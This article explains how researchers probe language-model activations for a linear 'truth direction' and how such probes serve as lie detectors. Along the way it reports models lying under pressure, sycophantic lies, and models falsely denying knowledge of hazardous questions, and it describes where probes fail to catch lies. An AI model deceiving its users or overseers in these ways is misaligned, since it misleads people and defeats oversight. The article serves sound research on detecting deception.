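# Is truthfulness linear in language-model representations, or does it need non-Euclidean geometry?

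## What would it mean for truth to be linear, or curved?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every token. Researchers can often separate true statements from false ones by applying very simple classifiers to these numbers. Many conclude that models store truth as a direction, a straight line through the space of internal states with false statements towards one end and true ones towards the other. Other researchers have found concepts that lie along curves in that space, and truth directions that shift with the subject or the conversation. The disagreement matters in practice because, of the lie detectors available for language models, these classifiers need the least computation.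 It is also partly verbal, since "truth is linear" can mean at least three different things.

### From a sentence to a score

The sentence "The city of Paris is in France" follows a template from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), a study of how models represent plain true and false statements. As a model processes the sentence, it holds a vector of numbers, called an activation, at each layer and token position. Most of the work discussed here takes activations from the residual stream, the running sum that each layer reads and adds to. In Llama models with 70 billion parameters, each activation has 8,192 entries, so it is a point in 8,192-dimensional space. Marks and Tegmark read the activation at the full stop, where information about the whole statement tends to collect.

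A probe is a small classifier trained on such activations while the model stays fixed. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers because one can place them at every layer of a network without disturbing it. A linear probe multiplies each entry of an activation h by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, which gives the score w·h + b. The points that score zero form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and an equally flat boundary in 8,192 dimensions.

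In an invented two-dimensional example, suppose the Paris sentence has the activation (2, 1) and the probe has weights (1.5, −0.5) and constant −1. The score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−s), turns a score s into a probability that the statement is true, which is 0.82 here. If "The city of Paris is in Japan" has the activation (0, 1), it scores −1.5, for a probability of 0.18.

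The weights can come from logistic regression, which adjusts them to fit the probabilities to the labels as closely as possible, or from the mean shift, which is the average activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones. Marks and Tegmark use the mean shift both unchanged and corrected for how activations vary within each class. These methods produce different hyperplanes from the same data, but all of them give a flat boundary.

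A linear probe's perfect fit to its training examples is very little evidence that truth is linear. One of Marks and Tegmark's datasets has 354 statements, and in a space of 8,192 dimensions some hyperplane will separate 354 points for almost any labelling, even a random one. The evidence that counts is the probe's performance on statements it was not trained on.

The usual measure of that performance is AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose three lies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest answers score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1.0, and a value below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed. Transfer is performance on a kind of data the probe did not learn from, such as statements about arithmetic for a probe fitted to statements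 about cities.

AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks lies above honest answers, but a working detector also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that ranked one set of lies well but flagged none of them at a threshold that flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. This can happen when both lies and honest answers score lower on a new dataset than they did on the old one.

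### False statements, wrong answers and lies

Truth probes and lie detectors have different targets. A lie here means an assertion that the model itself represents as false. Suppose a model consistently represents Sydney as the capital of Australia. If it answers "Sydney", it gives an honest but wrong answer. If a prompt pressures it to deny what it represents as true and it answers "Canberra", it is lying even though the answer is correct.

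Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built this distinction into *The MASK Benchmark*. They ask a model about a fact several times without pressure and treat a consistent answer as its belief. They then raise the same fact in a situation that rewards a false statement. Accuracy compares the belief with the facts, and honesty compares the statement under pressure with the belief. Their definition of a lie also requires an intent to mislead, which they write into the scenarios but do not check case by case. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (rank correlation 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60), so a detector of false statements cannot replace a detector of lies.

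Role-play makes it harder to decide which answers to label as lies. Ren and colleagues leave out obvious role-play because it may not trigger genuine deceit. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) studies it directly, using models instructed to play flat-earthers, medieval physicians and similar characters. It counts an answer as a lie when it contradicts what the same model says as a default assistant, because the user reads the same falsehood whatever produced it. A probe that scores badly on this data might therefore be a bad lie detector, or it might be tracking a different, defensible notion of belief.

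| Data | Where the text comes from | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| True/false statements (Marks and Tegmark) | The researchers' templates | Whether the statement fits the facts |
| MASK, accuracy (Ren and colleagues) | The model, without pressure | Whether its answer fits the facts |
| MASK, honesty (Ren and colleagues) | The model, under pressure | Whether its answer contradicts the one it gives without pressure |
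| Role-play answers (von Klinski and colleagues) | The model, in a persona | Whether its answer contradicts the default assistant's |

Sometimes the wording of a reply does not reveal whether it is a lie. Liars' Bench, a large collection of lies and honest replies by open models, has a dataset in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. For one Llama model, Al Zami and colleagues found 190 replies that consist of exactly the sentence "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 are lies, because the model had shown elsewhere that it knew, and 112 are honest. A detector can separate them only by using information about the question or the model's knowledge. Over the whole dataset, however, a rule that only checks whether a reply denies knowledge reaches an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. A high score is therefore weak evidence for a representation of lying until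 researchers rule out such shortcuts.

### Three claims behind one phrase

The idea that truth is a direction is a case of the linear representation hypothesis, whose best-known wording is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025 and found that its meaning varies. A strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature is represented this way, is already contradicted by circular representations of weekdays. A weak form, that some features are, is hardly possible to refute, and neither form settles whether truth is linear.

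In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), interpretability researcher Chris Olah pointed out a further ambiguity. "Linear" may mean that a feature is one-dimensional, or that features add together and scale as vectors do, in which case a feature may occupy several dimensions. Yao, Li and Liu argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) that the hypothesis is a family of claims, each needing its own mathematical structure. Three of these claims matter most for truth.

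The **flat-boundary claim** is that, for given data and a given layer, some hyperplane separates the activations of true statements from those of false ones. We can test this by comparing linear probes with nonlinear probes on held-out examples. Clearly better results from the nonlinear probes would count against the claim. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) sets up such a comparison for deception, with methods ranging from logistic regression and the mean shift to nonlinear combinations of features.

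The **one-direction claim** is that the same direction separates true from false across topics, types of lie and conversations. The evidence is transfer, meaning whether a probe trained on some of these cases works on others. A failure to transfer doesn't refute the claim, because the training data may not have been enough to identify the shared direction. Suppose true statements about cities sit at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), while on a second topic true statements sit at (−1, 1) and false ones at (1, −1). A probe trained only on cities may use just the first coordinate, and would then get every case on the second topic backwards. But a probe with weights (1, 2) separates true from false on both topics, giving every true statement a score of 1 and every false one a score of −1.

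*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in real models. Probes exceeded an AUROC of 0.95 on the kind of data they were fitted to, but those fitted to ordinary truths fell to about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe fitted to all the kinds together did well on each. Poor transfer is therefore evidence against a particular probe, but it is evidence against a common direction only if joint training also fails.

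The **distance claim** is that Euclidean (straight-line) distance between activations reflects differences in meaning or output, and that a straight path from one activation to another passes through sensible intermediate states. Evidence on this claim comes from measuring whether distances match those differences, and from steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs.

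A successful linear probe does not support the distance claim. If we multiply the first entry of every activation by ten and divide the probe's first weight by ten, every score stays the same, but two activations that differed by 1 in that entry now differ by 10. More generally, Yao and colleagues point out that reading out a property with w·h + b requires no notion of length or angle, whereas distances, norms and cosines do. The way we measure angles matters in practice. When Ying and colleagues tried to predict transfer from the angle between two probes' weight vectors, the ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variation, while a cosine that weights each direction by how much the data vary along it explained 98%.

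The one-direction claim implies the flat-boundary claim, because a direction that works on every dataset gives each one a flat boundary. The constant b may have to differ between datasets. The claims are otherwise independent, as two drawings show.

### An arc and two rings

In a simple example, activations lie only on the rim of a clock face of radius 1, along the arc from ten o'clock through twelve to two o'clock. False statements cluster at ten and true ones at two. A vertical line through twelve separates them perfectly, so the flat-boundary claim holds. The straight-line distance between the clusters is 1.73, but the path along the rim is 2.09. The midpoint of the straight path lies well inside the clock, where no activations occur.

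The arc is a simple manifold, a smooth and possibly curved surface on or near which activations lie. Its curvature is the rate at which it bends, which for a circle is one divided by the radius. The geodesic distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them that stays on the manifold, here 2.09. The term also covers path lengths under a metric that varies from place to place, such as the Fisher metric, which measures a step by its effect on the model's output. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) computes geodesic distance by dividing a path along a fitted surface into 150 short pieces and adding their straight-line lengths.

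The gap between the two distances can be much larger. If the arc runs from seven o'clock over the top to five o'clock, with one cluster at each end, the clusters are 1 apart in a straight line and 5.24 apart along the arc. They are close in Euclidean distance but as far apart as two points on the manifold can be, and the vertical cut still separates them.

Curvature can help a linear probe. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) shows that a model can represent a quantity z along an arc while keeping one coordinate proportional to z, so a linear readout still recovers z exactly. If the curve bends through further dimensions, linear readouts can also recover z² and higher powers. Curved representations would therefore be useful in a network whose layers rely heavily on linear operations.

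In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found a real example of such an arc, though for a concept other than truth. They gave a small Llama model strings of random numbers and looked at how it represented their average, which ranged from 300 to 700. The activations formed a curve. Linear probes, which use flat boundaries, told the averages apart with an accuracy of 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. But a probe fitted to two neighbouring values worked only for values nearby, so no single direction served the whole range. Steering in a straight line from 300 towards 700 made the model predict far too wide a spread of numbers along the way.

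It is less obvious that truth has a curve of this kind. An average can take any value between 300 and 700, but the simple datasets label each statement as either true or false. Many different paths could connect two tight clusters, so finding a truth manifold would require cases in the middle, such as statements the model is unsure about.

In the other drawing, the true statements lie on a ring of radius 1 and the false ones on a ring of radius 3 around the same centre. A circle of radius 2 separates them without error, but no straight line can. Every point of the inner ring lies between points of the outer ring, so a line with the whole outer ring on one side has the inner ring on that side too. If the points are spread evenly around each ring, every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5.

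The rings are a counterexample to the flat-boundary claim, but they don't require non-Euclidean geometry. The rule that separates them, whether a point is less than 2 from the centre, uses ordinary Euclidean distance. Evidence that a boundary is curved is therefore not evidence that distance is non-Euclidean, or vice versa.

Whether the rings count as nonlinear also depends on which layer we examine. If we add a third coordinate equal to the squared distance from the centre, the rings lie at heights 1 and 9, and a flat plane at height 5 separates them. A later layer can compute such a coordinate. Alain and Bengio found that classes in image networks became steadily easier to separate linearly with depth. Anyone who claims that truth is linear or curved therefore has to say at which layer.

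### What hangs on it for lie detection

A linear probe takes one multiplication of vectors per reply and might catch a lie that leaves no trace in the text. Such probes do fail, and the remedy depends on which claim is false. If the boundary is curved, the detector needs a more flexible classifier. If the direction changes from one kind of lie to another, it needs more varied training data or several probes.

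Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight published linear probes on three sets of examples in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it, such as following instructions or being the likelier continuation. Every probe failed on at least one set. They then fitted a new linear probe to elementary facts, including answers that conflict with an instruction, and it passed all three. The new probe's boundary was still flat, so the improvement came from better training data. This shows that a linear probe's failure doesn't prove that truth is curved, though it doesn't prove that flat boundaries suffice for lies in general.

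If the distance claim fails, the consequences are less direct. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue that there is little reason to expect activation space to be flat, and that two activations should count as close when they lead to similar outputs. This matters for steering and for any detector that compares an activation with its neighbours. Any effect on linear probes is less obvious, because their scores don't involve distances.

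Training a linear detector, however, usually does depend on the ruler. Logistic regression on activations normally includes a penalty that keeps the sum of the squared weights small, and Yao and colleagues note that this penalty changes with the ruler. The tenfold rescaling described above left every score unchanged, but it changes this sum. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, many hyperplanes fit the training data equally well, and the penalty determines which one becomes the detector. A different ruler would pick a different hyperplane, which might transfer better or worse to new lies. Information geometry could therefore in principle improve a lie detector even if its boundary stays flat.

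## What is the evidence for a truth direction?

The idea that models store truth as a direction grew out of three early studies. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks to classify statements as true or false from a model's activations, then tested them on topics left out of training. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues searched without labels for a probe whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to one, a method called contrast-consistent search. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li, Patel and colleagues made a model's answers more truthful by shifting its activations in the direction from the mean for false answers to the mean for true ones.

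These probes might have detected truth, or only something that correlated with it in their training data. To distinguish between these possibilities, Marks and Tegmark looked for visible structure in the activations, tested whether probes transferred between datasets, and checked whether altering a model's activations changed its answers.

### Simple statements and a control for probability

Marks and Tegmark studied Meta's LLaMA-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote sets of statements about facts so simple that the models almost certainly learned them. They cover which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, and which of two numbers between 51 and 99 is larger. Each set has a counterpart with the opposite wording, such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'", or "smaller" in place of "larger". They also joined city statements with "and" and "or", and used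 three messier collections from earlier work as further tests.

Truth probes might be detecting probable text rather than true text, because true sentences tend to be more predictable than false ones. For the affirmative city statements, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigns to the text. For the negated city statements, the correlation is −0.63. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, which would make the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark also built a control set of 10,000 non-factual texts that end in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. Probes fitted to this set did worse than chance on some of the datasets where truth and probability diverge, so probability alone can't explain what the truth probes detect.

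Marks and Tegmark ran a swapping experiment to find where the model might represent truth. They gave the 13-billion-parameter model a few labelled examples, followed by the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, and had it label that statement. They then replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from a run on the true statement that Toronto is in Canada, and recorded how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". Swaps had an effect at the city's name, at the statement's last word and full stop, and at the very end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Marks and Tegmark took the activations at the last word and full stop as the likely location of a truth representation.

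They plotted these activations with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, without using labels. In the two larger models, true and false statements formed separate clusters along the top two directions for every curated dataset. The direction separating true from false was often the same across datasets, but not always. In the 13-billion-parameter model, "larger" statements and "smaller" statements separated in opposite directions, while in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated in the same direction. The smallest model grouped number statements by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

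### Mass-mean probing

Marks and Tegmark's preferred probe uses the mean shift, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, with μ⁺ and μ⁻ standing for the two class averages. The probability that a statement with activation x is true is

p(x) = σ(θ·x),

where σ is the logistic function and x has the dataset's average subtracted. They call this mass-mean probing. It involves no optimisation.

A second version corrects for how activations vary within each class:

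p(x) = σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations after subtracting each class's average. Suppose θ = (2, 2) and, within each class, the activations have two uncorrelated entries with variances 4 and 1. The corrected weights are (0.5, 2), so the noisier entry gets less weight. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, logistic regression with unlimited data gives the same weights up to scale. Marks and Tegmark use the corrected form on held-out statements from the training dataset and the plain form on other datasets, where the training covariance may not apply.

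The direction that best separates true from false statements can differ from the direction along which the model stores truth. Suppose a model stores truth along one direction and another feature, such as city size, along a direction that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel the interference from city size. This improves classification on that data, but the weights no longer point along the truth direction. The mean shift from false to true statements still does, provided that city size is balanced between the two groups.

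The methods classified statements about equally well in the larger models. Marks and Tegmark fitted probes only to number comparisons, including both "larger" and "smaller" statements. Whichever method they used, the probes correctly labelled more than 95% of the statements about Spanish translations in both the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. Statements about numbers and Spanish vocabulary have little in common apart from truth, so this is some of the best evidence for a shared direction. Transfer was weaker in the 7-billion-parameter model. Adding statements with the opposite wording to the training data improved transfer, because a feature that accompanies truth in one set and falsehood in the other then cancels out.

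### Making a model treat false statements as true

A probe can read information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses the truth direction, Marks and Tegmark added it to the activations of false statements about Spanish words, subtracted it from those of true ones, and had the model label each statement true or false. They scaled each probe's direction so that adding it gives the average false statement the same probe score as the average true one. An effect of 0 means that the labels did not change, and an effect of 1 means that the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it normally does true ones, or the reverse.

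| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
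| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mass-mean direction from city statements had several times the effect of the logistic-regression direction, although both probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that it has found the direction the model relies on. The difference in effect was much smaller in the largest model.

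The last row weakens the causal evidence. A direction taken from likely and unlikely text, with no reference to truth, closed 70% of the gap in one condition. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 for affirmative statements about Spanish words, the only statements used in the interventions, so Marks and Tegmark suggest that pushing an activation towards "probable" may also push it towards "true". Transfer to negated statements is stronger evidence against the probability explanation than the interventions are. Neither result can distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "easy to verify", because every statement in the curated data is uncontroversial.

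### The trouble with "not"

A few months earlier, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) had shown that truth probes can fail on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters and tested them on statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes that classified affirmative scientific facts with an accuracy of 0.81 to 0.83 scored only 0.37 to 0.41 on negated ones. Across two topics and three layers, five of six results were worse than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the affirmative version of every test statement to the training data, as well as negated statements from the other topic, but accuracy rose only to between 0.53 and 0.63. These probes were neural networks with three hidden layers, so they failed even though they could learn nonlinear boundaries.

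Contrast-consistent search did no better. It trains a probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one, with one of them close to zero. A probe can satisfy both conditions by detecting the word "not". At two of the three layers, Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did almost exactly that, averaging 0.97 and 0.99 for affirmative statements and 0.04 and 0.01 for negated ones. Accuracy at telling true statements from false ones was between 0.50 and 0.57.

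They concluded that the probes had learned some property that coincides with truth on the training data, such as "true and contains no negation". More data would rule out some of these properties, but it could never rule out "true and widely believed", because researchers can only label statements whose truth they know. Requiring consistent probabilities doesn't rule it out either, because the probability that a sentence has this property and the probability that it lacks it also add up to one.

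### A second dimension

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler answered the negation problem in *Truth is Universal* (2024). In their account, statements vary along two truth-related directions, which together span a truth subspace. They approximate the activation a of a statement by

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P.

The vector μ is the average activation for the statement's topic. The number τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the polarity p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both polarities, while the contribution of the polarity-sensitive direction t_P changes sign when the statement is negated. True and false affirmative statements therefore separate along t_G + t_P, and true and false negated statements separate along t_G − t_P.

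In an invented two-dimensional example, let μ be zero, t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). The affirmative true statements are at (1, 2) and the affirmative false ones are at (−1, −2). A mass-mean probe fitted to these has weights (2, 4), the difference between the two points.

| Statement | τ | p | Activation | Score with weights (2, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 10 |
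| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −10 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −6 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 6 |

The probe classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly because it relies mostly on the second coordinate. That coordinate is +2 when the sentence pairs Paris with France and −2 when it pairs Paris with Japan, whether or not the sentence contains "not". So the probe mainly detects whether the city is in the country.

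An affirmative probe transfers to negated statements when t_G is longer than t_P, because its score gap between true and false negated statements is proportional to (t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P), which equals |t_G|² − |t_P|². If the two directions are equally long, the probe does no better than chance. If t_P is longer, as here, the probe scores false negated statements higher than true ones.

Fixing the probe requires no curvature. The four activations are the corners of a rectangle, and the vertical line through zero separates the true pair from the false pair. Fitting the same probe to all four statements gives weights (2, 0), which score every true statement 2 and every false one −2. Bürger and colleagues' detector, TTPD, also has a flat boundary. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes TTPD as projecting an activation onto a truth direction and a polarity direction,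 then applying logistic regression to the two resulting numbers. These two linear steps are equivalent to one set of weights, so TTPD is still a linear probe.

TTPD classified simple statements with 94% accuracy. Bürger and colleagues also tested it on scenarios in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself produces lies, where it reached 95%, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression and 73% for contrast-consistent search. Bürger has since become more cautious. In their stress tests, he, von Klinski and colleagues describe current lie-detection probes as "far from reliable".

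Later measurements support the account of negation. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, fitted separate truth directions to affirmative and negated statements in a small Qwen model. The cosine between them was −0.415, so they point partly in opposite directions. The affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but only 0.079 on negated ones, where the general direction reached 0.954.

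*Represented but misread* (2026) reports the same reversal in two open models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, before any instruction training. A probe fitted to simple statements about cities separated true from false negated statements with the wrong sign, by more than one standard deviation in each model. These early versions also answered questions about negated statements badly, even though the right answer could already be recovered from their activations with other probes. Further training corrected the answers. A linear truth signal can therefore be present before a model uses it properly.

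### Which layers and which models?

The relative length of the two directions changes as a statement passes through a model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes to affirmative city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layers 4 to 10, the probes classified affirmative statements almost perfectly but reversed true and false almost perfectly on negated ones, with an AUROC near 0. By the middle layers, they classified both correctly. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about a third, and after that t_G explained more than t_P. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a passing stage in the model's processing of truth.

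Marks and Tegmark's plots show the same progression in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction from false to true city statements is opposite for affirmative and negated statements. The two directions are at right angles in later layers and finally align. These are the three cases in the algebra above.

Better models also seem to have more consistent truth directions. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to affirmative statements on six topics and tested the probes on the negated versions.

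| Models, base and chat or instruct versions | Topics on which probes transferred to negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 (base), 6 of 6 (instruct) |

Bao and colleagues take this as a reply to Levinstein and Herrmann. They argue that the inconsistency lies in weaker models, and that simple probes find a consistent truth direction in models that have one. The choice among four probes, one of them a nonlinear network, made little difference from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards.

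The trend is less clear than the table suggests because Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, which is a low bar, and read each model at only one layer. For the Llama-3.1-8B models this was layer 12 or 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly matched, so the equation would predict mixed results. The same probes might have done better a few layers later. Depth alone does not explain Levinstein and Herrmann's failures, however, because they read the last layers of their model. They also used an older model and took activations from the statement's last word instead of the full stop. Marks and Tegmark found that differences between the words themselves sometimes dominate at the last word.

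To check that the truth direction was not an artifact of the probes, Bao and colleagues also repeated the procedure on Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, using statements about animals. Their four probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model, so the direction comes from training.

In the trained model, probes fitted to single statements did better than chance on statements joined by "and" and "or", though "or" was harder on three topics. They also transferred to exam questions, trivia, and questions about a passage in the prompt. On the exam questions, probes fitted to simple statements generally did better than probes fitted to other exam questions. Transfer has been much weaker on other kinds of task.

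Bao and colleagues used a probe to filter a model's answers to trivia questions. They sampled 20 answers to each question from Llama-3.1-8B, and 55.3% of these were correct. They then kept only the answers that the probe rated as more likely true than false, about four in five. This raised the share of correct answers to 64.1%, but more than a third of the remaining answers were still wrong.

### Why would training produce a truth direction?

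Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that models trained to predict text learn to track truth, without being told which statements are true, because false statements tend to occur together. In a collection of 2,913 news articles annotated for whether reported events had happened, about 2% of the clear-cut cases were false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were scattered at random. Detecting one false statement can therefore help a model predict the next statement.

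Ravfogel and colleagues tested the idea in a small artificial setting. Each training example has two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as France's capital followed by Paris, then Churchill's nationality followed by British. With probability ρ both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts can check whether the first attribute is correct and infer whether to expect a correct second one. When there are very many possible attributes, this inference improves the prediction of the second attribute by the binary entropy of ρ, which is 1 bit if half the examples are true and 0.08 bits if 99% are.

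They then analysed a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with a single layer, attention spread evenly over the preceding tokens, and a separate coordinate for every word. In the solution that training finds, the layer does the following:

1. For a subject, it adds the attribute it has memorised for that subject and subtracts the subject itself.
2. For an attribute, it adds the subject to which that attribute belongs and subtracts the attribute itself.
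3. At later tokens, attention combines these contributions. If subject and attribute match, they cancel. If they do not, four separate terms remain.
4. A normalisation step divides the whole vector by its length.

The cancellation makes the vectors for true examples shorter than those for false ones. A linear probe cannot separate the classes by length alone because one surrounds the other, as with the two rings. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no flat boundary separates them at this stage. In this model, they become linearly separable after normalisation, a nonlinear step that divides each vector by its length. Suppose every vector also contains the same fixed component of size 1, and that the four leftover terms of a false example have size 1 each. The true vector has length 1, and the false one has length √5, or about 2.24. After normalisation, the fixed component is 1 for the true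 example and about 0.45 for the false one, so a threshold between these values separates them.

Normalisation also makes the model more confident about the second attribute after a true first pair, which is how the signal improves prediction. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in an even simpler version, three steps of gradient descent are enough to produce the pattern of additions and subtractions.

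When a one-layer model learned all its parameters, with 512 subjects and 99% true examples, learning had two phases. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500, and quite suddenly. Around the same time, the model became less confident about the second attribute in false examples. Small transformers trained on English sentences went through the same phases.

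Llama-3-8B, a full-sized model, behaves in some of the ways the theory predicts. The correct completion of a statement was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding a multiple of the mean shift at layer 11 raised the probability of the correct answer again. These results don't show that Llama computes truth by the same cancellation, and Ravfogel and colleagues present the mechanism as probably one of several.

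The assumptions also limit what the theory can explain. In its artificial world, each subject has one attribute, errors are uniformly random, "true" means the attribute that most often follows the subject in training, and there is no word for "not". A statement is therefore true exactly when its subject and attribute belong together, which is the property the affirmative probes detected instead of truth. The theory explains well how a model could learn to represent that match along a direction, but not how larger models learn the general direction that also works for negated statements.

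## Do curved boundaries separate true from false better than flat ones?

Most of the probes used as evidence for a truth direction have flat boundaries. Their success shows that a hyperplane separates true from false statements fairly well, but a curved boundary might do better. A short calculation shows what we can learn by comparing linear and nonlinear probes.

### When is a flat boundary the best possible?

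Suppose the activations of true statements follow a normal distribution with mean μ₁ and covariance Σ₁, and those of false statements follow one with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀. If true and false statements are equally common, the classifier with the fewest errors calls an activation x true whenever the "true" distribution has the higher density there. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is

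s(x) = −½(x − μ₁)ᵀΣ₁⁻¹(x − μ₁) + ½(x − μ₀)ᵀΣ₀⁻¹(x − μ₀) + c,

where c does not depend on x. The boundary is the set of points with s(x) = 0. Multiplying out the brackets gives terms that are quadratic in x, terms that are linear in x, and constants. If both classes have the same covariance Σ, the quadratic terms cancel and leave

s(x) = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹x + constant.

If the activations for true and false statements are Gaussian with means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same covariance Σ, the best classifier is a linear probe with weights Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), the weights used in Marks and Tegmark's corrected mass-mean probe. No curved boundary can classify more accurately than this probe, however much data there is. If the covariances differ, the log-odds also contain the term −½xᵀ(Σ₁⁻¹ − Σ₀⁻¹)x, and the best boundary is quadratic.

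Even when the best boundary is curved, it may be only slightly more accurate than a flat one. Suppose that, along a single direction, true statements have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while false ones have mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The best rule classifies a statement as false if it lies above 1.24 or below −2.57, because the false statements' wider spread makes them more likely at both extremes. But only 1.1% of false statements and 0.5% of true ones lie below −2.57, so the lower threshold raises accuracy by just 0.3 percentage points. Curvature matters much more if both means are 0, since a linear probe then has an AUROC of 0.5, while a rule that uses the distance from zero classifies 66% of statements correctly.

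If a nonlinear probe clearly outperforms a linear one, that suggests true and false statements differ by more than a shift in their means. Finding no gain is weaker evidence against such structure, because the structure may exist but improve accuracy only slightly, or the probe may have had too few examples to learn it. In 4,096 dimensions, a full quadratic boundary has about 8.4 million more weights to learn than a flat one.

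### Flat and curved rules on the same answers

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, with correct and incorrect answers to each. The model read a question with one of its answers, and a probe classified the answer as correct or incorrect from the activation at the last token. No question appeared in both the training and the test data. Logistic regression reached AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.97.

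They then looked for a smaller space that contains the signal, using partial least squares to find the directions along which activations vary most closely with the labels. Probes restricted to these directions did best with two to eight of them. For GPT-2, the smallest model, AUROC fell from 0.758 with three directions to 0.621 with 32, because a probe with limited training data starts to fit noise in the additional directions. A boundary that depends on several directions can still be flat, as in Bürger and colleagues' two-direction detector.

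Cho and colleagues also ran a causal test on five of the models. They searched for a small set of directions where swapping the coordinates of a correct and an incorrect answer would flip the predicted correctness. The swap worked best with one to five directions. On Qwen2-7B, they added the probe's direction to the activations while the model answered questions, which lowered its error rate from 56% to 52%. Subtracting the direction raised the error rate to 61%, while random directions changed it by less than one percentage point.

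The direct comparison of boundaries took place in the eight-dimensional subspace, on nine models.

| Rule | Boundary | Average AUROC over nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer class average | Flat | 0.852 |
| Logistic regression | Flat | 0.845 |
| Vote among the nearest training examples | Can curve | 0.834 |
| Support vector machine with a kernel | Can curve | 0.831 |
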